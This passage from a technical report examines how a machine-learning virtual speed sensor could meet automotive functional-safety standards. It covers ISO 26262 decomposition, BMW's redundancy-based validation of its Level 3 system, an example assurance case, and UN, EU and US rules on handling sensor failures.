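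Three of the four documents are due to change. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but the next edition is being drafted. A 12-week ballot on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) began on 14 October 2026, and the comment period for a working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2026) closed in March. Both drafts still exclude nominal performance, so the next edition is unlikely to settle how accurate a virtual sensor must be. ISO has also marked ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 for revision.

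### Correct code can give a wrong speed

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) examines how the software requirements of ISO 26262 apply to learned components. It lists six ways to detect errors: range checks, plausibility checks, detection of data errors, external monitoring, control-flow monitoring and diverse software design. Range checks and control-flow monitoring work the same way for a neural network as for ordinary code. A range check would reject a speed of −5 km/h, and control-flow monitoring would detect a skipped program step. Neither would detect an estimate of 100 km/h when the true speed is 120 km/h. A plausibility check against the accelerometer might detect that error if the estimate changed too suddenly.

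Engineers usually train a network on a powerful computer and then use a code generator to convert it into a program for the car's processor. This conversion can introduce errors, for example by rounding numbers too coarsely. Certifying the code generator, or comparing the program's outputs with the trained network's, can show that the two match. But even a perfect conversion preserves the network's own errors, so if the network estimates 100 km/h when the car is travelling at 120 km/h, the program will too. Checking the network's accuracy requires tests against an independent measurement of the car's speed.

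### When can two channels share an ASIL?

ISO 26262 permits these combinations when engineers use ASIL decomposition to divide a requirement between two redundant elements:

| Original level | Permitted combinations |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

QM (quality management) means ordinary development without an ASIL. A carmaker with an ASIL D requirement for speed measurement might therefore hope to develop both the sensor and the virtual sensor to ASIL B. After decomposition, the pair must still meet the original target for random hardware failures.

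The elements must be sufficiently independent because the reasoning holds only if two separate mistakes would have to coincide. If the sensor software and the estimator use the same subroutine to convert wheel rotation into speed, a single wrong wheel radius in it makes both values wrong, and developing two elements to ASIL B gives no more protection than developing one.

Each element must also meet the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues concluded that BMW's radar, lidar and camera channels could not, because each sometimes misses an object. They therefore kept every channel at the original level, even though a software error in one channel alone could not affect the car's response. A learned speed estimate would have the same problem. If it were unusable in 0.5% of emergencies, it would not fully meet the requirement by itself, however independent it was.

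*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) likewise warns that each redundant learned component may have to keep the original level. It calls for at least three such components for a reliable output, with either different kinds of input or different models, training data and development teams.

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*. They propose a network with a separate branch for each type of sensor, all feeding a shared internal representation, so the system could continue with the remaining sensors if one failed. They compare this design to decomposition, but their implementation converts lidar data into a depth map, aligns it with the camera image and processes both with a single transformer. An error in the alignment or the transformer could therefore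 affect both sensors' data. The paper reports no experiments and leaves proof of independence to future work.

Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could let engineers calculate how software faults and performance limits interact, and use the result to set each element's safety level. Until the standard is revised, a carmaker would probably have to develop a machine-learning virtual sensor to the full safety level, or give the safety-critical work to simpler software, as Bosch proposes with its monitor and deterministic fallback.

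### What BMW did to get a system approved

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling and colleagues describe a framework that supported its development, release and approval, and so shows the kind of evidence that has satisfied a regulator. The numbers in their examples are illustrative and do not describe the real car.

The framework starts from a positive risk balance, which means the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers, with an added safety margin. If human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, the system must cause fewer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour.

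Engineers then divide the permitted risk between dangerous scenarios. In one, the vehicle ahead steers around a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Suppose this happens once in 50 hours, and failing to react would cause a death in 10% of cases. With a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the permissible probability of failure is

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one failure in two million encounters. Demonstrating this directly would take about two million successful trials.

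BMW relies on redundancy. In its example, radar, lidar and camera each have their own channel, with a neural network trained on separate data. Each channel checks whether an object is within a safety distance that depends on the car's speed, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three channels request it. Separate software handles normal, comfortable driving and is not safety-critical, because the three channels can overrule it. The real car uses a slightly more complicated design, which switches to a safe fallback path when the car violates the limits of at least two channels.

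This design reduces the amount of testing. Suppose engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure probabilities as *p*₁ = 1/1002, *p*₂ = 2/1002 and *p*₃ = 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

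*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete car as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate.

As with Berk and colleagues' voting sensors, the saving depends on the sensors failing independently. A shared cause that blinded all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000 would make the true failure probability about ten times higher, and engineers would have only a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 encounters. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) also concludes that engineers have to rule out shared weaknesses or include them in the statistics. BMW's framework includes them. For example, radar and lidar can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background, so the engineers measure each sensor's performance separately for stationary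 objects.

The three channels do share one input, the car's own speed. As with the Dependability Cage's safety zone, a speed reading that is too low would make the safety distance too short. All three channels would then request braking too late, and the vote would not reveal the error. Werling and colleagues leave uncertainty in the car's speed out of their example for simplicity. Elsewhere, they suggest injecting speed errors while replaying recorded data, to measure how the errors affect the distance at which the system detects obstacles. A carmaker could do the same with the typical errors of a virtual speed sensor.

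Engineers next simulate each scenario many times, randomly varying traffic, sensor errors and braking. In the blocked-lane example, the first result was 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, more than seven times the limit for all scenarios combined. Engineers solved this by limiting how much faster the car may travel than traffic in the next lane. Similarly, limiting the car's speed after a sensor failure could make a less accurate speed estimate acceptable.

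After launch, a team can review every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet and switch the system off on roads where incidents cluster. Werling and colleagues report that the Personal Pilot is performing as expected, but give no figures.

### An assurance case for a virtual speed sensor

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a virtual speed sensor, the main claim might be:

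*If the car loses all its wheel-speed signals at up to 130 km/h, its speed estimate stays within 2 m/s of the true speed until the car stops, which takes no more than 30 seconds.*

Braking from 130 km/h at 2 m/s² takes 18 seconds, which leaves 12 seconds to reach the hard shoulder. A speed estimate 2 m/s too low shortens a 1.2-second following gap by 2.4 m. Anti-lock braking would need a separate solution.

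The table shows what the carmaker would have to demonstrate and how much of it published studies supply.

| Item | What the carmaker has to show | Supplied by published studies? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car can tolerate an error of 2 m/s throughout the stop | No, this depends on the car and its controllers |
| Operating limits | The claim holds on the roads and in the weather where the car may use the system | Partly. Freydin and Or's speed error tripled on a rough road, and Macak's networks made their largest speed errors when one wheel slipped badly |
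| Accuracy after failure | The estimate is good enough to control the car from the fault until the stop | Partly. Dahal and colleagues tested speed estimates with simulated failures, but on recordings. Brandt and colleagues controlled a real car, but using an estimate of sideslip angle |
| Independence | One event is very unlikely to disable both the sensor and the estimate | Partly. Freydin and Or's speed network needs no wheel signals, but the rate of shared failures is unknown |
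| Monitoring | The car notices a failed sensor or a bad estimate in time | Partly. Abdulkareem and colleagues identified faulty speed signals during simulated braking, but only one at a time |
| Time limit | The estimate remains good enough for 30 seconds | Partly. Accelerometer drift is easy to calculate, but learned speed estimates lack tests over complete emergency stops |
| Field data | The estimate works as expected in customers' cars | No |

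The partial results can't simply be combined, because they come from different vehicles and some concern other quantities. The most serious gap is in the evidence on accuracy after a failure, because the Lexus became unstable when its forward-speed signal failed.

Field data on real failures would also accumulate slowly. If 100,000 cars each drove 400 hours a year and the speed measurement failed once in a million hours, there would be about 40 failures a year. The carmaker could collect far more data by running the estimator in the background and comparing it with the working sensor. The comparison would reveal errors on unusual roads, but the sensor is a poor reference when the wheels slip.

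### What regulators require after a sensor failure

The legal requirements depend on whether a person or an automated system is driving. UN Regulation No. 13-H, which covers passenger-car brakes, requires a warning light if a sensor fault affects the anti-lock system. The driver can keep driving without anti-lock braking, so the regulation doesn't require a backup speed estimate.

Driver-assistance systems can steer and brake, but the driver remains responsible. The UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, accept that a system might not follow every country's traffic rules, because the driver's involvement compensates for this. Werling and colleagues explain that a supervising driver simplifies the safety argument. For lane keeping, a simple limit on steering force can prevent sudden swerves, while the driver handles milder errors. One lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours might then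 be acceptable, a rate that a carmaker can demonstrate in road tests. A virtual speed sensor would probably be easier to approve in a car that the driver must supervise than in one that lets the driver look away.

For Level 3 systems that keep the car in its lane, UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to prompt the driver to take over when a failure prevents normal operation. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, but a single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation.

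A backup speed estimate may therefore have to last through the warning and the stop. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels 361 m during a 10-second warning and then takes 9 seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The regulation requires the car to remain safe during this time but lets the manufacturer choose the backup. A Council of the EU document listed No. 13-H and No. 157 among many regulations that the UN's vehicle-rules forum might amend in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

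The forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems at that June meeting, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version for countries that use official approvals is UN Regulation No. 185, which is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

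According to the forum's session reports, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is an assurance case about safety, so a manufacturer would have to present an argument much like the one above.

Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a British paper from September 2026, faults are among the reasons for bringing a car to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' name for a minimal risk condition. The paper also lists open questions about how to assess the remaining risk and what the car may do afterwards. According to another British paper, some requirements in the regulation have no matching provisions for assessing them.

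In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through the manufacturer's internal processes, without AI tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model. This would make it easier to improve a virtual sensor but would let the manufacturer decide how thoroughly to retest a retrained network.

The reporting rules may also miss some useful evidence. *ADS*, an April 2026 proposal from the engineering organisation SAE, noted that the draft required manufacturers to report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. A car that misjudged its speed and stopped in the middle lane might therefore not have appeared in these reports.

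The EU's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require the driving system to detect its own failures and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition if it can no longer drive safely. Like the UN rules, they specify the result the manufacturer must achieve but not which backup to use.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves cars mainly to existing vehicle law and adds no direct requirement for a failed car sensor. But the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements include accuracy and robustness, and the Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Future vehicle rules could therefore require more evidence about learned components.

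In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars instead of obtaining approval in advance. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the global rules in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with comments open until July 2027.

There appears to be no published account of an approved car that replaces a failed speed or distance sensor with a learned estimate. In BMW's example, the neural networks interpret data from working radar, lidar and cameras, and if a component fails, the driver takes over or the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Tesla's networks estimate distance without a ranging sensor, but they do so all the time rather than only after a sensor fails, and a driver has to supervise.
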